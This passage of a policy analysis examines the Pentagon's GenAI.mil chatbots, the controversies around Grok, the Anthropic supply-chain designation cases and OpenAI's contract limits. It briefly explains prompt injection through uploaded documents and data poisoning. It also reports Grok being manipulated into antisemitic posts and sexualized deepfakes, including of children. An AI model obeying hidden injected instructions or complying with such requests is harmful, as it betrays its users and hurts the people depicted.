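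NIPRGPT's user count also complicates the Pentagon's account of how fast adoption has been. Michael said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025, but NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 before it closed that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The 700,000 may include people who tried it once, but so may the 1.7 million for GenAI.mil. By the August launch, the number of users had grown about twentyfold from Michael's figure, but about two and a half times from NIPRGPT's.

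The new tools did not arrive especially fast. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months to prepare, although the unnamed official who spoke to Vincent described the Pentagon as "moving at wartime speed". Google was faster, by its own account. Hudgins said that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached GenAI.mil on the day of its public release.

None of these officials compared GenAI.mil with what Chinese military offices use, so it is hard to tell whether the platform has put the United States ahead. They showed that many people had logged in and assumed that this would lead to a military advantage. That is plausible if staff learn to use the tools well. However, in June, when Michael counted 1.5 million users, he said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waitlist.

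Oversight has grown more slowly than use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the finding in October. Some members of Congress want to add checks without giving up speed. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next defense bill includes a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. A bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

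Stanley has rejected calls to slow AI development. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," he said in late September, according to Graham. His argument addresses calls for the United States to stop while others continue, but not the view that the chatbots should stay and more people should be trained before using them.

### An approved tool instead of a consumer chatbot

Michael said many Pentagon employees already used chatbots at home and wanted them at work. If the department does not provide one, some will presumably use the chatbots on their phones. Anything they type there goes to a company's servers under consumer terms, whereas data on GenAI.mil stays in a government environment.

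A ban alone may not stop staff from using consumer AI tools, because even security officials find them convenient. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, used ChatGPT for work in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026). He had a temporary exception from CISA's block on the chatbot, so his use was authorized.

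GenAI.mil had been open for six months and had well over a million users when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, issued the June 2026 warning about shadow AI that NOTUS cited. The agency was evidently still concerned even though an approved chatbot was available. ChatGPT and Grok may draw in people who disliked Gemini, but the Pentagon has not published figures on unauthorized use before and after the launch, so nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many people have switched to the approved tools.

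For those who do switch, GenAI.mil deals with the risk of sensitive work ending up in a consumer account. This substantial benefit is probably the strongest part of the supporters' case. Withers told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in an interview about the plan to add ChatGPT, that official tools are one step toward preventing the loss of information. Withers also recommended training and skepticism, because the systems can be unreliable and users may trust them too much.

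Other risks remain on an approved system. Someone can upload a file that it is not cleared to hold. An attacker can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document so that the chatbot follows them when a user asks for a summary. A secure server does not prevent this, because the user brings the document in.

Agents carry greater risks because they can act as well as write. In April, the NSA (2026) and Australian and other agencies published guidance on agents that covers risks they inherit from language models. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official working on a separate cyber defense program worried about adding agents that adversaries could attack, saying "now we're exposed". The same concern would apply to any agent on GenAI.mil that can open files or act for its user.

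Michael played down the difference between GenAI.mil and older software. He said the Pentagon has guardrails and written policies for it, much as it has rules for web browsers. The comparison works for forbidden searches but less well for made-up information, since a chatbot can invent a source in a report that an officer then signs.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense law, Congress ordered a cybersecurity assessment of authorized AI tools as well as shadow AI, including models from foreign countries of concern. It also told the Defense Department to set training requirements for staff and to write a security policy covering data leaks, prompt injection, tampering with models and attacks through suppliers.

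The assessment was due by 31 August 2026, the day ChatGPT and Grok launched on GenAI.mil. Three weeks earlier, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* had noted the deadline and described the administration's aim as moving faster while keeping "the security requirement real". It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

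## The case against using Grok in military work

Critics had objected to Grok in government for more than a year before the Pentagon put it on GenAI.mil. They pointed to the antisemitic posts and sexualized pictures the public chatbot had produced, and some federal officials thought it was too easy to manipulate. Others worried about false material from X or Elon Musk selling AI to an administration he had worked for. Several of the best-known complaints were about Grok in civilian agencies or on classified networks, so they apply only partly to GenAI.mil.

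### What the public chatbot produced

In July 2025, the month xAI won its Pentagon contract, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts, according to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Days earlier, Musk had boasted of major improvements to the chatbot. Grok had also denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk said users had manipulated the chatbot, which was "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation is not very reassuring, because users who can manipulate a chatbot into praising Hitler can probably manipulate it in other ways.

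In December 2025, X users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexual images. Grok often complied, and some of the images showed children. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), a letter from the consumer advocacy group and its allies, cited an estimate of about one such image a minute on 28 December, or some 1,440 a day. In a March letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cited researchers who put the total at more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. The estimates differ so much that either the volume rose sharply in January or the researchers counted different things.

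Governments reacted quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. It could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth to partner with Musk's Grok for 'AI exploitation' in Pentagon* (2026). U.S. state attorneys general also opened inquiries. xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users, and Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The Examiner argued that Gemini and ChatGPT had also produced sexualized images without a similar backlash, but gave no figures for any of the three.

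SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reported that a British Labour MP had filed a High Court claim in mid-2026 alleging that Grok had made sexually explicit images of her without her consent. The site also reported a French criminal investigation into whether someone had used the deepfake controversies to inflate xAI's valuation before a corporate deal.

The deepfakes are better evidence about how carefully xAI releases its products than about the risks of using Grok to plan a supply route. The false and hateful text is more relevant, because staff will ask Grok for text. For everyday paperwork, the most relevant complaint may be one from Warren's office, which said that Grok had given wrong names, dates and details when people asked about historical events and natural disasters. Her office acknowledged that all generative AI makes such errors, and it did not show that Grok made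 more of them than its rivals.

### Hegseth's speech and the January outcry

On 12 January 2026, days after the deepfakes became an international scandal, Hegseth told SpaceX employees in Texas that Grok would join Gemini on the Pentagon's network later that month. He promised to make "all appropriate data" from military IT systems available to AI, and said the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke". He did not mention Grok's problems in his speech. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* reported that the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about them.

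The "global outcry" in that headline was about the images, while criticism of Hegseth's plan came mainly from American journalists, campaigners and Democratic senators. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) said the chatbot had a "partisan, even Nazi, slant" and noted that the strategy the Pentagon published that day did not mention the ethical use of AI.

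Hegseth said the Pentagon would choose suppliers by judging their models on factual accuracy and relevance to the mission, and that it wanted models that work "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The last criterion was aimed at models that refuse to help with military tasks, whereas Grok's critics complained that it was too willing to produce things it should refuse. Of the three criteria, only factual accuracy addresses their complaint, and Hegseth did not say how the Pentagon had measured Grok's accuracy.

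The strategy also banned models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from giving "objectively truthful responses". The Pentagon wrote this as a rule against diversity, equity and inclusion programs, but it could also apply to a chatbot tuned in another political direction. Musk developed and marketed Grok as an alternative to "woke AI", which was an obvious reason to check it for such tuning.

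### Warnings from inside the government

The most serious objections came from federal officials who had reviewed the model. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (27 February 2026) described a report by a GSA team, which found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. This meant that, without extra protections, the model was too ready to do what users asked.

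GSA officials were told to add xAI's logo to a website where federal employees could try different AI models. They added the logo but kept Grok off the site, largely because of safety concerns. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, told the Journal that the agency had rigorously evaluated xAI's models through its internal review process.

According to the Journal's sources, the NSA conducted a classified review of several models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said recent testing showed it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data behind a model with false or biased material.

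During the Biden administration, the Pentagon office now in charge of GenAI.mil declined to use Grok. Its concerns included weak guardrails, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws) by xAI. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026. His team had sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command, and the Journal's sources said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. Johnson did not confirm this and pointed the paper to a LinkedIn post praising his team.

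Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told the Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and would put Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future", which took another six months. He did not address the reviews in the statement the Journal quoted.

This evidence is stronger than a list of embarrassing posts because the reviewers compared Grok with other models and were considering government use. However, most of the Journal's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot read the NSA review. That review was also 21 months old when Grok for Government launched, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

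### Futurism's Greenland test

In the week of Hegseth's speech, the technology site Futurism reported a small test in Wilkins's *Grok Is Getting Access to Classified Military Networks*. The site had asked several chatbots about a hypothetical invasion of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally. Only Grok gave operational suggestions. The others refused, citing international law and other ethical issues.

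Wilkins described the test in two sentences. He named ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok, and implied that other chatbots were tested. He did not give the prompts, the model versions or the number of times Futurism asked. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different tries, and a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer. The test took place more than seven months before the government version launched. At most, it shows that Grok once answered a question that some of its competitors refused.

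Whether Grok was wrong to answer is also debatable. Military planners think through hypothetical operations as part of their job, and a tool that refused to discuss an invasion would be of little use to them. The Journal reported that US officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Wilkins thought Grok's willingness to answer was dangerous because he believed Hegseth's Pentagon was already conducting illegal attacks and that a compliant chatbot would make them easier.

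The GSA team's finding is better evidence of the same tendency. An overly compliant chatbot can also be a problem in an office. For example, if someone asks it to justify a contract award that has already been decided, it may do so confidently when a warning would be more useful.

### Live data from X

The live insights from X that the CDAO promised in December 2025 could bring false posts into military work. Posts on X can affect Grok's answers if xAI trains the model on them or if the chatbot looks them up while answering a question. Warren raised the training risk in September 2025, complaining that Musk had invited X users to help train Grok and that they had responded with conspiracy theories and disinformation.

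Letting Grok look up live posts on X would create a more immediate risk. Anyone can post within seconds of an event, including a foreign government trying to mislead American officers. An analyst who reads X directly can see who posted a claim and judge the account. A chatbot that condenses hundreds of posts into a paragraph may leave out much of that information, and the paragraph may look more reliable than the posts it summarizes. However, X often carries news before other sources do, and staff could check a summary that links to each post.

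The Department of War did not mention X in its launch release or explain the omission, so it is unclear whether this risk exists on GenAI.mil. If the department dropped the connection to X, staff would be safer from false posts but would lose the main feature meant to set Grok apart from Gemini and ChatGPT.

Six Democratic senators were also worried about Pentagon data reaching Musk's companies. In a letter published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026), they asked Hegseth whether X or any other company would have access to the Pentagon's prompts, Grok's outputs or the logs. OpenAI has promised not to train its public or commercial models on GenAI.mil data, but the Pentagon made no such promise about Grok in its launch release.

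### Musk as supplier and political figure

In 2025, Musk led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), as a special government employee. Concerns about a conflict of interest began while he was there. In May of that year, Reuters' *Musk's Grok AI use in US govt sparks privacy, ethics concerns* (2025) reported that DOGE was using a customized version of Grok to analyze government data, allegedly without going through normal procurement.

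The Pentagon contract followed in July. A former contracting official said xAI's inclusion "came out of nowhere" when the department had been considering other companies for months. Warren asked whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration". In September, the GSA made Grok available to every federal agency, and Musk publicly thanked Trump for it, according to Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025). In Public Citizen's February 2026 statement, *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, J.B. Branch said "political favoritism for Elon Musk" could not substitute for independent testing.

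The public evidence for favoritism is circumstantial. Warren put her concern as a question, and the former official described an unusual process but did not show that Musk or Trump had interfered. xAI's contract had the same ceiling as the other three suppliers' contracts, and the Pentagon wanted several suppliers, which gave it a reason to include xAI. The Pentagon rejected Grok under one president and bought it under the next. That could be a favor to Musk, but the new administration also cared less about the safety objections that had kept Grok out.

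SpaceX's work as a defense contractor creates a more concrete conflict of interest, which the senators raised in February, just after SpaceX acquired xAI. GenAI.mil can hold companies' contract bids, and the Pentagon expects equipment buyers to use Grok for market research. A procurement officer could therefore use a SpaceX product to study a market in which SpaceX competes. Warren had warned in 2025 that she saw no sign xAI's contract limited Musk's ability to collect and use data about his competitors. Technical controls and contract terms could prevent him from doing so, but the Pentagon has not published the terms.

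### What critics asked for, and the official answers

Public Citizen and its allies wrote to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. The first two appeals, both from Public Citizen, were *New Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*, sent with the civil rights group Color of Change, and *Follow Up Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*. The senators wrote to Hegseth, and Warren (2026) wrote to him again in July 2026, after the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.

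| Date | From | To | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Public Citizen, Color of Change and allies | OMB | Block Grok across federal agencies |
| 10 September 2025 | Senator Warren's office | Hegseth | By 24 September: say whether officials discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government; whether DOGE reviewed it; what work it covers; how the Pentagon will use Grok; who is accountable for failures |
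| 29 October 2025 | Public Citizen and allies | OMB | Suspend Grok's deployment |
| 2 February 2026 | Public Citizen and 29 other groups | OMB | Suspend Grok under the GSA contract; investigate its failures and how the government bought it; say whether anyone checked it against federal AI rules; require disclosure of all safety tests; give the legal basis for keeping it |
| 9 February 2026 | Six senators, via Senator Ossoff's office | Hegseth | By 2 March: set out the rules on AI use; explain how the Pentagon will prevent racist, antisemitic and sexual output; say whether it reviewed past incidents and compared Grok with rivals; protect service members' data; say who can see prompts and outputs |
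| 15 March 2026 | Warren | Hegseth | By 30 March: provide the agreement on classified use and all communications with Musk and xAI; describe safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks; answer the concerns of the GSA, the NSA and the former responsible AI chief; explain plans for classified and operational systems; describe any formal testing |
| 6 July 2026 | Warren | Hegseth | By 20 July: among other things, provide the terms agreed with all eight companies; say how xAI's February terms differed; explain how the Pentagon picks a model for a task and what tests it uses to compare accuracy |

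Of the seven letters, the senators' letter of 9 February deals most directly with the plan to put Grok on GenAI.mil. Public Citizen wanted OMB to suspend the GSA contract, but the Pentagon had its own contract with xAI, so a suspension might not have kept Grok off the platform. Warren's two 2026 letters mainly concern classified systems, though her questions about testing apply equally to unclassified ones.

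Public Citizen's legal argument was that Grok fails the administration's own standards for government AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI", which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Public Citizen argued that a chatbot that denies the Holocaust fails both requirements. It added that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had agreed in Senate testimony that such output would break the rules. OMB guidance also tells agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. The argument's weakness is that it assumes the version the government uses has the same failures as the public chatbot.

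Officials have said little in public. The group got no reply from OMB to either of its 2025 letters, according to Decrypt. When a reporter asked about Warren's first letter, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "the department responds directly to the author", according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*. Hegseth may have answered some of the senators privately. In July Warren complained of a "continued refusal" to answer questions about the Pentagon's AI contracts, but she cited an earlier letter about Anthropic, not her March letter about Grok.

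By that summer, the dispute had also spread to Grok's reported role in strikes on Iran and to pollution from a data center near Memphis. *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers both.

### Criticism since the launch

A SecureWorld roundup of reactions, published the day after the launch, found the response to Grok more mixed than the response to ChatGPT, for reasons that it said "predate this week's announcement". Its examples, Warren's letter of September 2025 and the British and French cases, all predate the launch.

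SecureWorld also reported that trade-press writers, whom it did not name, accused the Pentagon of replacing a safety-conscious supplier with one that puts speed first. But the Pentagon signed its agreement with xAI in December 2025, two months before it broke with Anthropic, and at that point planned to offer both companies' models.

Later criticism extended beyond Grok. In an opinion piece on 7 September, Michael Aaron Cody attacked the spread of corporate AI through the military. On 29 October, the senior minority-party members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations. They wanted to discuss vendor contracts, cybersecurity safeguards and the retention of AI-related documents, according to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026).

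### How the government version differs

The best answer to many of these objections is that staff on GenAI.mil do not use the public chatbot. A company might prevent some of the failures critics have listed by changing a chatbot's instructions, filtering its answers, cutting it off from outside data or retraining the model. Grok for Government is an xAI model "tailored for federal use", according to DefenseScoop, but neither the Pentagon nor the company has publicly explained what the tailoring involves.

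The known differences between the government and public versions of Grok are mostly in where the tool runs and how staff organize their work. One complaint in Warren's March letter was that hundreds of thousands of supposedly private Grok conversations had appeared in Google search results. The controlled government environment, which has IL5 accreditation, should make that kind of exposure much less likely, but it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse a bad request.

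The Pentagon's release did not list image generation among the tool's features, but it remains unclear whether staff can make or edit pictures with it. If they cannot, the deepfake problem largely disappears on GenAI.mil. A repeat of the July 2025 posts is harder to rule out, because those were text and Musk blamed them on the chatbot being too compliant. xAI has had more than a year to fix that, and may have done so.

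An independent test could show how much has changed. The Pentagon published no test results with the launch, and SecureWorld cited no outside evaluation of the government version when it asked whether military editions differ from commercial ones. The federal reviews the Journal described all took place at least six months before the launch. A useful test would put the same work questions to Grok for Government, ChatGPT Mil and Gemini, count the errors, and then try to get each one to break its rules. The Pentagon could run such a test without revealing anything classified, since all three tools are for unclassified work.

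## The dispute over what limits apply to ChatGPT Mil

Most objections to Grok are about how the chatbot behaves. Critics of OpenAI's military work have worried more about what the contract allows the Pentagon to do with the company's models, and how anyone outside could find out. OpenAI has published parts of one agreement with the Pentagon, but it covers classified networks, and GenAI.mil is unclassified. It is therefore unclear which limits, if any, apply to ChatGPT Mil.

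Reporters who raised the issue of ChatGPT Mil's limits at the launch usually did so in connection with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on its own limits.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such provisions, called lawful-use terms here, let the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the supplier's own policy. On 9 January 2026, three days before his speech at SpaceX, Hegseth ordered officials to put them into every contract for AI services.

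Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed other military work, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing laws, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models could eventually resolve his objection about weapons, but his objection about surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law.

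Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's order, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept lawful-use terms. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

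Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and ordered military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

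### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Lin heard the case involving a 2010 procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the one involving the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it, or see what staff typed into it. The government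 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and MeriTalk noted that the department could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

The launch reports appeared days after this ruling and could mention no other. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2-1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

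The two judges in the majority read the 2018 law broadly, as covering any person who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, quoted them as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. This partly answers Lin's finding about deployed models, because a supplier that cannot change a deployed model can still decide how the next one behaves.

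The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, but the courts disagree about the officials' motive. Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that they excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term. There is evidence for both conclusions. Hegseth set the deadline over the contract term, but he and Trump then went well beyond declining to buy the product.

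Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, had already complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less certain of their position.

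The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take up the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

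### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic. The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

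OpenAI nevertheless accepted the principle that Anthropic had rejected. Under the contract, the Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". The limits that follow are narrower than the red lines in OpenAI's summary. The table compares the two.

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract language | What the language leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information"; since 2 March, also no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Surveillance that nobody intended |
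| No directing of autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires human approval |

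The limits on weapons and automated decisions therefore depend on the government's own rules, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. The blogger drew337494 made a similar point in *Perfectly Transparent* about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons that the contract cites. As the contract describes it, the directive requires rigorous testing of such weapons but does not forbid them.

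In response to concern that the Pentagon might loosen its policies, OpenAI said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not weaken the limits. The published language only partly supports this. It cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. Other parts of the contract may settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them.

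The language on surveillance is stronger, mainly because of a provision OpenAI and the Pentagon added on 2 March, two days after the company's announcement. It rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The inclusion of bought data matters because buyers can learn a lot about people without collecting the data from them directly. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

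But "intentionally" and "deliberate" are important qualifications. Amodei had warned that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended, and that would not break a rule against deliberate surveillance.

### How OpenAI says it enforces the limits

Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on its "safety stack", the protective systems around the model, which it says it fully controls. These include classifiers, programs that can flag or block forbidden requests. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

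The company also delivers its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is reasonable for a weapon that has to keep working after it loses its connection. It applies less to a model in a data center that analyzes information and suggests what to attack, since that model does not need to be on the weapon.

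OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of labs that rely mostly on usage policies, and the court record supports the comparison. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the military used Claude. If OpenAI's systems work as it describes, it could notice a violation that Anthropic would have missed, but outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of how well those systems work.

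OpenAI's extra control could also become a liability. One of Michael's complaints about Anthropic was that it could "alter system guardrails and model weights", and OpenAI openly claims the right to run and update its guardrails. Since the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier's motives do not matter, the Pentagon could probably make the same case against OpenAI if their relationship broke down. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI may hesitate to enforce its red lines in a serious dispute.

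### The reaction to OpenAI's deal

Amodei gave the harshest response. In a 27 February memo to his staff, published by The Information, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said "just straight up lies". He had inside knowledge of the negotiations, but he was also writing about a rival hours after the government had cut off his company.

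On 13 March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The case was about the supply-chain risk designation, and OpenAI's management had also told the government that Anthropic should not get that label. The brief is therefore not good evidence that the OpenAI employees opposed their company's contract.

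The employees were part of a broad group that supported Anthropic. The docket shows briefs for the company from 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute, among others. Most of them do not compete with OpenAI or work for it, so their briefs are better evidence than Amodei's memo that concern about the Pentagon's methods went beyond the industry. However, they objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, not to its terms with OpenAI.

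The complaint most relevant to ChatGPT Mil was about secrecy. A post on longform.social pointed out that the public had neither a signed contract to read nor a Pentagon statement listing the same red lines as contract terms. OpenAI chose which passages to publish. Readers can check its summary against those passages, as in the table above, but cannot tell whether the rest of the contract strengthens or weakens them. Senator Warren asked for these terms, among others, in her July letter to Hegseth.

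### Whether the limits cover ChatGPT Mil

OpenAI wrote that the February agreement was for "deploying advanced AI systems in classified environments". ChatGPT Mil runs on a site for unclassified work, which suggests that different terms apply to it.

OpenAI has said much less about GenAI.mil. In its post of 9 February, before it announced the red lines, it said its models on the platform would have safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". It did not mention surveillance, weapons or automated decisions. A month earlier, Hegseth had ordered that all AI contracts include lawful-use language, so the contract for ChatGPT Mil very likely contains it. It is unknown whether the contract also contains the red lines.

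NOTUS reported on the day of the launch that the Pentagon had not said in its announcement whether the restrictions in OpenAI's separate agreement apply to ChatGPT Mil, or whether staff could use the tool for intelligence analysis. When NOTUS asked about intelligence analysis, targeting and weapons work, a Pentagon official cited only the IL5 certification.

That reply does not answer the question, because IL5 limits what data a system may handle, not how staff may use it. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for data up to IL5, the same level as ChatGPT Mil, while Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force. The Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic drop those bans, which it would have had no reason to do if the IL5 authorization already determined what staff could use Claude for.

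Surveillance is a more realistic concern on GenAI.mil than weapons control or targeting. The military is unlikely to steer weapons through an office chatbot, and much of the information for choosing targets is classified, but officials can buy unclassified data about Americans. The Marine Corps' ban on entering personally identifiable information would prevent much of this surveillance, but the rule covers only one service, which could change it without asking OpenAI.

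The red line on automated decisions may matter most for an office tool like ChatGPT Mil. Without using any classified data, a manager could ask it to rank people for promotion or recommend which contractors to drop, and then approve whatever it produced. Even if the February terms applied, the published language would help only where another rule already required a person to approve the decision.

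At the launch, OpenAI's Joe Larson told Vincent that the company was combining its tools with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions". This sounds like the red line on automated decisions, but Larson did not say that the contract requires any of it. Either side could clear this up by publishing the terms for GenAI.mil. Doing so would probably not reveal military secrets, since the tool is for unclassified work and OpenAI has already released language from its classified contract.

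### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but the public has no say over who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued after Lin's ruling that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. People can accept Thayer's argument without sharing Hegseth's politics. Those who like Anthropic's limits might dislike those set by a supplier that refused to let the military defend a particular ally.

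Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander would want to wait for that call during an attack.

The first argument for the supplier's side is that it knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. Amodei told the Pentagon that his limits came from how the models behave, including their failures, and that he was not second-guessing how it ran its operations. A manufacturer has good reason to refuse to sell its product for a job it believes the product can't do safely. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The word "veto" is therefore slightly misleading, because the Pentagon could still do what it wanted without Claude.

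Lawful-use terms also protect people only as far as the law does, and the Pentagon's lawyers are usually the first to interpret the law. People under surveillance often don't know they are being watched, so they cannot go to court. A contractual limit gives someone outside the government a reason to object, although it works badly if the supplier cannot see what the customer is doing.

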